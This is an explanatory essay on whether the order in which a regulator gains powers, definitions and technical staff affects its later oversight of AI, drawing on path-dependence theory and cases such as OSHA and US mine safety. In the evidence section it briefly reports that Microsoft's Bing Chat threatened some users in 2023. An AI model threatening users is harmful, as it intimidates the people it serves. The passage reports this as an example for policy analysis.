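# Does the order in which a regulator is built determine how well it later oversees AI?

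## What the question asks and how early choices can persist

A regulator is a public body that oversees an industry using powers that a legislature grants it. Most rich countries have regulators for medicines, aircraft, pollution and personal data, and governments are now setting up similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature can write definitions and grant powers within months, but it usually takes years to recruit people who can judge the technology and to work out how to measure what matters about it. The law therefore tends to come first, when legislators know least about its subject. Some of that early wording lasts. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still clears most of the new medical devices it reviews under a test that Congress wrote in 1976.

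A government can also hire experts first, let them study the industry for some years, and grant powers later. People who design regulators disagree about whether the order makes a lasting difference. This matters for AI evaluators, the public and private bodies that test AI models or audit their developers for dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, because many of them are new enough that the order is still undecided. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) argued that new AI institutions will be hard to change once they exist, and that early decisions about them will constrain later policy or speed it up. But Stix was applying a general theory of institutions when there were few AI bodies to test it on, so the claim is only as reliable as that theory.

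### What can come in a different order

Powers are what the law lets a body do, such as demand documents, inspect, license, order corrections, fine or ban. A statutory definition is wording in a law that sets what is regulated and by what test. Only the legislature can change it, unless the law provides otherwise. Technical capacity means the staff, money, tools and measurement methods that a body needs to judge the technology for itself. Money is part of technical capacity but can change separately from the rest. A budget may arrive well before the staff it will pay for, and a legislature may cut it later without removing any of the body's powers.

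Access means actually getting to see things such as internal records and unreleased products, or to talk to the engineers who built them. It is easily confused with the power to demand documents. A regulator may have that power but employ nobody who knows which documents to ask for, and a body with no legal powers may see a great deal because firms have chosen to let it in.

Build-out order is the sequence in which a regulator receives its powers, definitions, technical capacity and access. The length of the gaps between these steps also matters. Little can become entrenched if powers precede staff by six months, but after fifteen years an industry will have arranged itself around the law as written.

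### Typewriters and urns

The idea that early events can fix later ones became famous in economics largely through the example of the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still use a layout that dates from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had developed something close to it by rearranging the keys of his machine until its typebars jammed less often. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production, finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 such machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a more sensible arrangement of keys.

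David argued that touch typing decided which keyboard layout became standard. It appeared in the late 1880s, and typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Typists had reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had reason to buy the one most typists knew. Retraining a typist remained expensive while changing the keys on a machine became cheap, so manufacturers switched their machines to the layout typists already knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing. David called such a sequence path-dependent, meaning that events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome.

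David likened the process to a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw rises to 2/3. After a second red it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads in a row with a fair coin. The urn then holds four red balls and one blue, so red's share is 4/5.

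Red's expected final share is also 4/5. To see why, suppose the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*. With probability *r*/*n* the next draw is red and the share becomes (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Otherwise it becomes *r*/(*n* + 1). The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*.

So on average, the next draw and every draw after it leave red's share unchanged. Red's expected final share was 1/2 before the first draw. Three draws have raised it to 4/5, and later draws don't tend to bring it back down.

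Later draws also move the share less. When the urn holds four red balls and one blue, drawing a blue lowers red's share from 80% to about 67%. When it holds eighty red and twenty blue, the same draw lowers red's share only from 80% to 79.2%. After three red draws, blue can still end up with the larger share, but the chance is only one in sixteen.

The urn shows how much early accidents can affect the outcome, but it is a poor guide to the effect of *order* in the strict sense. Drawing red, red, blue leaves exactly the same urn as drawing blue, red, red. An early draw matters only because it changes the odds of later ones. The question about regulators is whether the same powers, definitions and staff produce different oversight when they are added in different orders.

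*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how early choices can persist. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people use it. Half of them prefer technology A and half prefer B. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that everyone picks it, whatever their preference. A later exposition, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, explains that the same adopters arriving in a different order can produce a different winner.

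In a toy version, adopters choose the technology they prefer unless the other is at least two adoptions ahead. If two people who prefer A are followed by two who prefer B, all four adopt A. If the order is reversed, all four adopt B. If the two kinds of adopter alternate, each technology gets two adoptions.

Order matters when each step changes the value of the next step or how people use it. This could well be true of regulators. If legislators define what an agency regulates before it hires staff, the agency will probably hire people to apply that definition. If it hires first, its own engineers may help legislators draft the definition.

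### How a rule entrenches itself

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) brought these ideas into political science. Many scholars used "path dependence" to mean little more than that history matters. Pierson proposed limiting the term to processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path becomes harder. This narrower sense is more useful, but it excludes cases where order matters because an early step provokes a reaction, as when an agency uses its powers clumsily before it has competent staff and the legislature takes those powers away.

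Arthur traced self-reinforcement to four sources: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's attempts to choose the option they expect to win. These take fairly ordinary forms in regulation.

Compliance investment is the most obvious way early choices persist. Firms spend money on laboratories, record systems and whole product lines to suit a rule. They cannot recover that money, and they would have to spend more to meet a new rule, even a better one. A firm that fought the rule at the start may therefore defend it ten years later. It may also defend the rule because it has noticed that the rule burdens newcomers more than established firms like itself.

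Precedent makes a legal definition harder to change. Each time an agency or court interprets the definition, similar cases become easier to decide the same way, and rewriting it would throw the earlier rulings into doubt. Even Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence theory, allow in *Path Dependence* (1998) that path dependence in law may seem self-evident given the role of precedent.

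A regulator's trained staff play the same role as David's typists. Reviewers, and the outside lawyers and consultants who deal with them, spend years learning to apply a particular test. The agency designs its forms and databases to collect the information the test requires, and its managers recruit people who are good at applying it. Replacing the test means retraining all of these people or replacing some of them.

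Firms whose products pass the existing test earn money from it, and can also spend some of that money on keeping it. Pierson stresses a political version of this loop, in which people who hold authority use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small initial advantage grows.

Pierson also argues that politics corrects its mistakes less well than markets do. A poorly designed agency doesn't lose customers to competitors, and observers can rarely tell which part of a complicated system has failed. Switching to a better design also burdens today's politicians, while their successors get the benefits. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly declined to use political capital on the long-run finances of Social Security because they were "some other guy's problem". Legislators may even make an agency hard to change so that their rivals can't take control of it, an idea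 central to theories that explain agency design by political bargaining.

All of this makes entrenchment plausible, but a regulator differs from the urn model in several ways. Legislators choose its first steps, often at the urging of people who expect to gain, whereas the urn's first draws are random. Whatever moved the legislators then may still be at work decades later. Each draw from the urn matters less than the one before, but a disaster, a court ruling or a new statute can change a regulator greatly even late in its life. Pierson grants that governments can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another, as Britain's did with the metric system, but considers such jumps rare where switching is expensive. Officials can also reinterpret an old rule, which changes its effect after it has been adopted.

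### Persistence and error

Much of the evidence for path dependence shows that things last. Pierson cites political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the forty founded before 1900, ten were still above that mark a century or more later. Those ten may have lasted because of self-reinforcement or because they were good at what they did.

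Liebowitz and Margolis built their critique in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* on this ambiguity. They call path dependence first-degree when an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because of a whim. It is second-degree when the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known that it would. It is third-degree when people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. In their view, only third-degree path dependence involves a "remediable" error and counts as inefficiency. Lock-in means that an early choice persists although people know of a better alternative and would have chosen it at the start, so it is a much stronger claim than persistence.

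Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous examples. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard designed by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. They report that Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study, and that other studies found little or no advantage to his keyboard. Sony's Betamax video recorder was supposedly a superior product that lost to VHS through bad luck. But Betamax had a two-year head start, and they argue that it lost because buyers wanted VHS's longer recording times.

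Liebowitz and Margolis argue on theoretical grounds that a known inefficiency gives people a chance to profit by correcting it. Arthur illustrated lock-in with a table of payoffs in which technology A gives its first adopter 10 and technology B gives only 4. The two are equal after thirty adoptions, and after a hundred B gives 34 and A gives 20. If each adopter looks only at the current payoff, all of them choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner can subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from the later ones.

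Nobody owns a statute, so an official who sees how to improve a definition cannot patent the improvement or borrow against its future benefits. For this reason, Pierson thinks the objection has limited force in politics. Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree, and describe themselves as less sanguine about avoiding such problems where law evolves from law. As contrary evidence, they point to a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of how US states adopted statutes on limited liability companies, which found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is a reason not to assume that first drafts will persist, but the states' dozens of legislatures could watch and copy one another, while a national regulator has fewer neighbours to learn from.

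David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the three-part taxonomy as of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. It is still useful for studying regulators because it exposes a gap in a common argument, which is that if a definition has aged badly, the legislature wrote it too early. If nobody could have written a better definition at the time, the error was of the second degree, and the real alternative was to wait, which has its own disadvantages. The remediable error may have been making the definition hard to change. Legislators usually know that they understand a new technology poorly, and they could let the regulator amend the wording or could set a date for reviewing it.

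### Change under old wording

Other critics doubt that early choices persist. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, note that important strands of research on path dependence treat true lock-in as rare. They argue that institutions mostly change gradually, and that researchers who look only for sudden breaks miss this change.

They describe four ways this happens. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, sometimes slowly. Layering adds new rules on top of the old or beside them, as when a legislature leaves an early licensing test unchanged but adds a duty to report accidents. Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. For example, a size threshold that once covered five firms may come to cover five hundred, or none. Conversion puts an existing rule to a new use, which officials can do when its wording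 is loose enough.

In their scheme, which of these to expect depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. If defenders can block repeal, challengers tend to use layering when the rule leaves little discretion, and drift is likely when it leaves a lot. If defenders are weak, a rule that leaves little discretion tends to lead to displacement, and one that leaves a lot tends to lead to conversion.

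One of their examples is a regulator, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress created it in 1964 under a law that was deliberately weak so that it would pass. Commission officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law expansively, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A forecast based on the commission's original powers would have been badly wrong. But this outcome depended on wording that was open to dispute and judges willing to read it broadly, which not every regulator has.

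Capoccia, a political scientist at Oxford, has responded to theories of gradual change by arguing that incumbents who control when reform comes up for decision can steer, delay or stop it. If so, gradual change still happens, but the early winners may influence how much.

The main consequence for a study of build-out order is that it has to measure change by what inspectors and reviewers did, as well as by the text of the statutes. A definition's wording may stay the same for forty years while its effect changes a great deal, or be rewritten with very little change in effect.

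### What would show that order caused an outcome

To show that the order in which a regulator was built affected its later performance, researchers first need evidence of who kept the early choice in place and how. It is not enough that a regulator began with powers and few experts and later performed badly. Firms might have cited their compliance spending when they opposed reform, or judges might have felt bound by earlier rulings. If such support kept the arrangement in place, the arrangement should become easier to change once that support weakens. If an early rule lasted and nobody ever tried to replace it, it probably lasted because it worked well enough.

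There should also have been a plausible alternative at the time. Someone should have proposed the other order, or another country should have been using it, and it should have looked feasible given what was known. Liebowitz and Margolis use this standard, which guards against hindsight. David adds that a fair assessment compares whole paths, not just their end points. A country that waited ten years for expertise might now have the better definition, but its citizens also lived with an unregulated product during that time.

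The hardest evidence to find is a similar regulator built in a different order. Pierson admits that having few cases and many variables is a serious problem for arguments about sequence. With regulators, order and outcome can also share a cause. A legislature hostile to regulation may postpone hiring at the start and then underfund the agency for decades. The agency will do poor work, and the delayed hiring will look like the reason. The best comparisons are therefore between regulators with similar budgets and political backing that were built in different orders, and there are few of these.

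Where no good comparison exists, Pierson suggests checking the intermediate stages. For example, if early powers harm an agency by leading it to hire lawyers instead of engineers, its hiring records from the first few years should show the imbalance well before any failure of oversight or later budget cut.

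## The case for building technical capacity before granting powers

If early powers lead an agency to hire lawyers instead of engineers, one remedy is to hire the engineers first. The fullest case for doing something like this with AI is *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now and to build the ability to regulate it well, in case that turns out to be necessary.

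The argument for building technical capacity first starts from four assumptions. First, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. Second, nobody can yet say with confidence what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, a technology that powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Fourth, institutions capable of this oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists to start building them.

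Winter and Bullock use these assumptions to argue against two rival policies. The first is to leave AI to the market. They think this is usually good advice, but that governments will step in anyway once AI has obvious military importance. A government that has no experts by then, they argue, will regulate too harshly or incompetently. The second is to write strict rules now. They reply that governments have a terrible record of predicting technology, and that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so a wrong early rule is hard to abandon. They assert this stickiness more than they demonstrate it, although much of the case for waiting depends on it.

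That leaves preparation, which costs taxpayers a good deal and AI companies very little. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, a 5% chance of improving such a transition justifies the expense. This calculation omits the chance that the new capacity does harm, for example because officials are tempted to use it too soon. They address that worry separately, arguing that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that hiring staff or collecting reports gives officials little to abuse. Out of the same concern, they do not recommend wider emergency powers.

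### What they would build now

Winter and Bullock's highest priority is information. Developers of the most capable models would report safety test results and security measures to a government office, and publish whatever is not sensitive. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Audits would come next, to check that companies have adequate safety plans and follow them. Employees could report serious dangers to a federal agency without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law.

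They would also expand testing. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate, and governments would subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Agencies would hire more experts than their current duties require and could keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Other measures include secure channels for sharing findings with allies and voluntary standards for protecting models from theft. Agencies, not legislatures, would define terms such as "frontier model", so the definitions could change with the technology.

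Several of these measures are legal powers. A government that compels reports and audits has already begun to regulate, even if it cannot yet block a product. LawAI's announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026) lists legal authorities, along with institutions and information channels, as things to build rapidly. The proposal would grant information-gathering powers early and hold back most powers to restrict what companies do.

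### Definitions written without expertise

The main reason to build technical capacity before granting powers is that legislators who do not understand a technology will probably define it badly. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) explains how this happens. Legislators usually cannot write what they care about, such as danger, directly into a law, so they use a proxy that is easier to recognise or measure. The law regulates the wrong things if the proxy was wrong from the start or later stops tracking the danger.

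One of their examples is a 1992 US law on home taping that placed royalties on digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules for them, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The law was obsolete within six years, and when the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the device.

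Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, defined them so broadly that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature repealed the law and passed a better definition. An engineer reading the draft would probably have caught the error. But the state corrected it quickly, so the case is evidence that early definitions go wrong, but not that such errors last.

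US export controls on supercomputers suggest that flexible definitions alone won't solve the problem. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then the measure had stopped working, because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that exceeded any limit, but the government kept using it until 2006. Officials could change the number and often did, but they also needed to recognise that they were counting the wrong thing, and to act on that.

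Winter and Bullock chose these cases to illustrate the problem, and they say they have not compared emerging technologies with others in any depth. They also describe a failure that is hard to explain by ignorance of a new technology. Read literally, the main US law against computer hacking could make it a crime to use an employer's computer for personal business, and the relevant wording dates largely from 1996, when computers were no longer new.

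California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this to argue that an agency should define which models a law covers. But earlier drafts of the bill let an agency update the definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them. If so, the definition was rigid because of a political bargain, and having more engineers in the state government might not have changed it. Winter and Bullock accept that delegation is less democratic, and that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can give agencies.

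### Borrowed judgement

A regulator that cannot judge AI technology for itself has to ask someone who can, often the company it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the answer. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that technical standards often contain decisions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. When a government relies on industry to write the standards, private companies make those decisions for the public.

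*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a formal model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm understands the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. In the model, the more complex the subject is, the closer the results are to what the firm wants. The firm also puts less effort into regulating itself if its aims differ from the agency's, because the agency could use what it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes.

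The model assumes that the agency cannot develop its own expertise, which is what people who favour building capacity first want to change. The model supports their case if hiring experts gives an agency an independent view, but that is less certain when most of the experts come from the industry. Nay and Paredes, in *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025), want agencies to recruit technologists from private companies, among other places, and expect this to make regulators more comfortable with changing rules to accommodate AI. Both work for the AI company Norm Ai. Their support suggests that technical capacity appeals to people with quite different hopes for what regulators will do with it.

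### A bad start

A regulator that starts work before it is ready may also fail in public and lose the support it needs later. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which began work in 1971, is one example. Congress had told it to adopt safety standards that industry associations had written for voluntary use, and gave it two years to phase them in. The Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973* recounts that OSHA adopted them all at once that August and earned a lasting reputation as a "nit picker". OSHA had also limited its hiring of inspectors because it expected most states to do the enforcement. Many did not, so it was poorly prepared to enforce the law nationwide.

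Some of the standards were trivial. *Workplace Hazards*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, mentions rules on open-fronted toilet seats and the height of fire extinguishers, and calls the standards OSHA's biggest embarrassment, though not its most serious shortcoming. Businesses attacked the standards once they were law, even though their own trade associations had written them as advice. In 1972 members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice passed an exemption for small employers, which failed only because President Nixon vetoed the spending bills containing it in a budget dispute.

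The damage lasted, but OSHA recovered some of its standing. Presidential advisers were still calling it "the leading national symbol of over regulation" in 1977, according to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. Bingham, its new head, promised to concentrate on serious hazards. The next year OSHA dropped 928 unneeded provisions, about a tenth of the text of its standards, according to the department's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*. Attempts to cut its budget failed. But in 1979 Congress exempted employers with ten or fewer workers in safer industries from most safety enforcement for one year. A proposal to make the exemption permanent failed in 1980, yet OSHA still lists a similar one under the 2026 spending law.

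It is hard to say how much of this came from the bad start. Small firms had reason to resist inspections however well OSHA performed, and rising inflation from 1978 gave politicians another reason to attack the cost of regulation. With more experts, OSHA might have used its two years to remove the silly rules, but it had those rules because Congress required it to adopt industry's standards.

### State laws and the people who apply them

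People who want to build capacity first can also point to American states, which are passing AI laws faster than they are hiring people to apply them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Many more state laws cover everyday uses of AI.

*“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes an inventory that California's legislature ordered in 2023. The state's technology department had to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. The state polled agency officials in two emails, then reported that there were none. But the unemployment insurance programme was using an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud, and the state health insurance exchange was using automated document processing to check eligibility. Siegel Singh blames a shortage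 of technical staff and a makeshift process. The federal government gave its agencies more guidance for a similar inventory, but many still failed at first to disclose all their uses, so technical help was not enough to get complete answers.

The shortage seems to extend beyond California. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, which found that state governments are rapidly creating senior AI posts but that many of these posts lack staff, money and authority. Because these officials lack powers as well as capacity, the survey does not show that states granted powers too soon. A law can also sometimes lead a state to add staff afterwards. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms,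 according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### Capacity without powers

Experts without powers may see only what companies choose to show them. Winter and Bullock's reporting rules and audits would address this, but only if a legislature grants those powers early. The Biden-era reporting rule, by contrast, was based on an executive order, and officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order, although the companies had not objected to the basic idea.

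Such a body may also lose its budget, or never get an adequate one. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. It has often had bipartisan support in Congress but has not received the money it needs. Ball also notes that government pay scales and slow hiring make it hard to recruit experts. Winter and Bullock agree about hiring, and say that even the UK AI Security Institute, the nearest real case of building expertise first, gets far too little money despite having about ten times as much as CAISI. They explain why governments should pay, but do not directly address what happens if a later government stops. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but Congress could still underfund it.

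Political control may also weaken an agency. When Bullock (2026) summarised the proposal in the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, a reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, and that this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

The most serious problem for Winter and Bullock's argument is that the government might build technical capacity and Congress might never grant the powers. They stress how rarely Congress legislates (only 27 bills became law in 2023) and argue against a broad ban on state AI laws because Congress would be unlikely to reverse it or replace it with federal rules. Congress's inaction also makes it risky to leave restrictive powers for later. By then, companies may also have built their businesses around the absence of rules and have more money to oppose new ones. Winter and Bullock's third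 assumption, that government will have to act once the danger is plain, implies a reply, but they offer no measurable test for when that point has come.

Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, proposes avoiding the problem by having governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but point out that a government office would still need the competence to tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

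### What has to be true

The case for building capacity first depends on several factual claims that the histories of other regulators can test:

- Definitions written without technical staff contain more serious errors than definitions written with their help, and legislatures take many years to correct them. Quick repairs like Nevada's count against this, as do expert drafts that fail just as often.
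- A regulator without its own engineers leaves technical decisions to the companies it oversees, and goes on doing so after it can afford engineers. If it takes the decisions back once it has the staff, the shortage did the harm and the order mattered little.
- A conspicuous early failure costs a regulator money or powers for years, compared with one that had similar political support and a better start.
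- Governments need years to assemble a competent technical staff, even when they have money and feel some urgency. If they can do it in a few months, they lose little by starting late.
- A body with experts and few powers can keep its access and its budget until a legislature acts, and the legislature does act when the experts find a serious danger.

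## The case for granting powers before capacity exists

After a decade in which coal mining killed more than 2,000 people a year, the U.S. Congress (1910) created a Bureau of Mines to study how to prevent accidents. It moved the Geological Survey's mine explosion investigators to the bureau but denied them any authority to inspect mines. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines only in 1941, according to *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* by MSHA, today's federal mine safety regulator. They could not order miners out of a dangerous mine until 1952.

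People who would grant powers first want the legislature to give an AI regulator its legal authority as soon as it can, even if the regulator cannot yet judge the technology well, with staff and methods to follow. They fear that a body built on expertise alone will wait a long time for that authority.

The right to enter coal mines seems to have helped federal inspectors reduce deaths. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, looked for changes in the trend of mining deaths around the dates of federal laws. They found that the 1941 law, which gave inspectors access but no power to make owners comply, significantly reduced the fatality rate, as did a 1969 law. The United States entered the Second World War seven months after the 1941 law passed, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The inspectors could also draw on thirty years of research by the Bureau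 of Mines, and it is unclear how much they would have achieved without it.

### What firms know and regulators don't

Much of what a regulator needs to know is in the files of the companies it oversees. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses this problem as a game in which each firm gains by sharing favourable information and withholding the rest. A regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure therefore hears mostly good news. A legal duty to report can correct this bias because it also applies to firms with something to hide.

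US law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the studies they have done on toxic substances. When the EPA offered to waive penalties for late reports, companies handed over 11,000 old studies. The legal duty alone had not made them do so, though some firms said the rules had been unclear. But the offer gave companies a reason to report only because the EPA had the power to penalize them.

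Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In 2023 Microsoft's AI search assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may turn up in court. The evidence a regulator wants may therefore not exist until a law requires someone to create it.

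Casper and his co-authors conclude that demanding strong evidence before passing any rule is self-defeating, because some rules are how governments get that evidence. They criticise arguments like the one California governor Gavin Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047, that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. They also criticise an article by seventeen researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence, though only for "highly committal" policy.

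Their historical examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, companies promoted doubtful science and told legislators that it was too early to act. The danger turned out to be real in all four cases, so they cannot show how often an early alarm is false. Tobacco is also a weaker example than it seems, because independent scientists had established the danger without the companies' files by 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets, after companies had lobbied against stronger wording. Politics explains that delay at least as well as missing evidence does.

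The FDA learned what it needed to know about cigarettes without the industry's help. Coglianese and colleagues describe how, in the 1990s, its staff traced former tobacco employees and read patent applications in which the companies boasted of methods for controlling nicotine. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco, so the agency could not act on what it had learned.

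### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI. Developers would register their most capable systems with the government, assess the risks and let outsiders assess them too, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who reported violations. Courts could compare a developer's paperwork with its competitors', which would give companies a reason to do it properly.

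They then compared seven governments as of February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five more. Brazil, China and South Korea had three each. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, which had built technical capacity but granted few powers, each had one, a government AI institute. The comparison counts laws, so it can't show whether officials in Brussels knew more about AI models than officials in London did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws in the EU, South Korea and California affect what companies do about risk.

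The dispute over evidence has since narrowed. The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommends policies designed to generate evidence, including independent assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Several of its contributors had signed the article that Casper and his co-authors attacked.

### Rare chances to legislate

Even a government that wants to grant powers later may not get the chance. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major policy change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. He called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most of these windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that attention can shift to a problem after a dramatic event and fade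 just as quickly, while solutions take years to develop.

*The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* mentions an 1865 bill for a federal mining bureau, but Congress did little until a series of disasters pushed it to act. Supporters of a US medical device law waited fourteen years for Congress to pass one. If AI causes a disaster, legislators may be willing for a few months to grant strong powers, and then not return to the subject for a decade. If they use those months to set up an advisory institute instead, they may miss the chance to grant those powers.

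Kingdon's theory also partly supports building expertise first. Because solutions take so long, people have to prepare them before the window opens, and an expert body without powers is well placed to do that. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. The theory therefore supports having a good draft ready, but not necessarily passing a poor one.

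How much a missed window matters depends on the country. Kingdon studied the US federal government, where the president, both houses of Congress and many interest groups can block a law. A British government with a firm majority can usually legislate when it chooses, so it risks less by waiting. Windows are also hard to recognise at the time. The California report argued in June 2025 that one was open and might not stay open, but people who want a law passed nearly always have reason to make that claim.

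### A race against the industry

In *Regulating AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Callander (2025) gives a different reason not to wait. In this account, the policymaker wants the rules that are best for society but does not yet know what they are. Laboratory tests can reveal only some of a technology's effects, so the policymaker has to watch it in use, learning more as the industry grows. The firms want rules that suit them, and growth gives them more political power to get them. By the time the policymaker knows what to do, the industry may be strong enough to prevent it.

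Callander gives no equations, but the argument can be stated with two thresholds. Suppose the policymaker discovers the right rule when the industry reaches size *L*, and loses the ability to impose it when the industry reaches size *P*. Waiting works only if *L* is smaller than *P*. Slowing the industry's growth delays both the learning and the loss of control, so it helps only if officials can learn much from research that does not depend on the industry's size. Otherwise the policymaker must either lower *L*, by learning more from an industry of a given size, or raise *P*, by making it harder for firms to turn size into influence. Powers to demand information lower *L*, while Callander's own proposals mostly raise *P*.

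Market power becomes political power through votes. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they listen to groups that can deliver votes directly or help to win them. Callander lists four things that determine how many votes an industry can deliver: how many people work in it or depend on it, how sympathetic the public is to it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. A very valuable company can still be weak on all of these except money.

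Firms also use political power against each other. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that favour their own methods. A newcomer with a different approach then risks having the rules turned against it, so it has reason to imitate the leaders. The industry may settle on whatever approach was tried first and leave better ones unexplored. Early rules therefore need care as well as late ones, because a detailed technical standard written today could entrench the leading AI companies' methods if those companies already have influence.

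Callander proposes that the legislature give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, and decide from the start whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency. Procedural hurdles such as the US Senate's filibuster, which usually lets 41 senators block a bill, would then make it hard for the industry to take that authority away. Another proposal is to shape the industry so that money, jobs and public goodwill don't all accumulate in the same firms.

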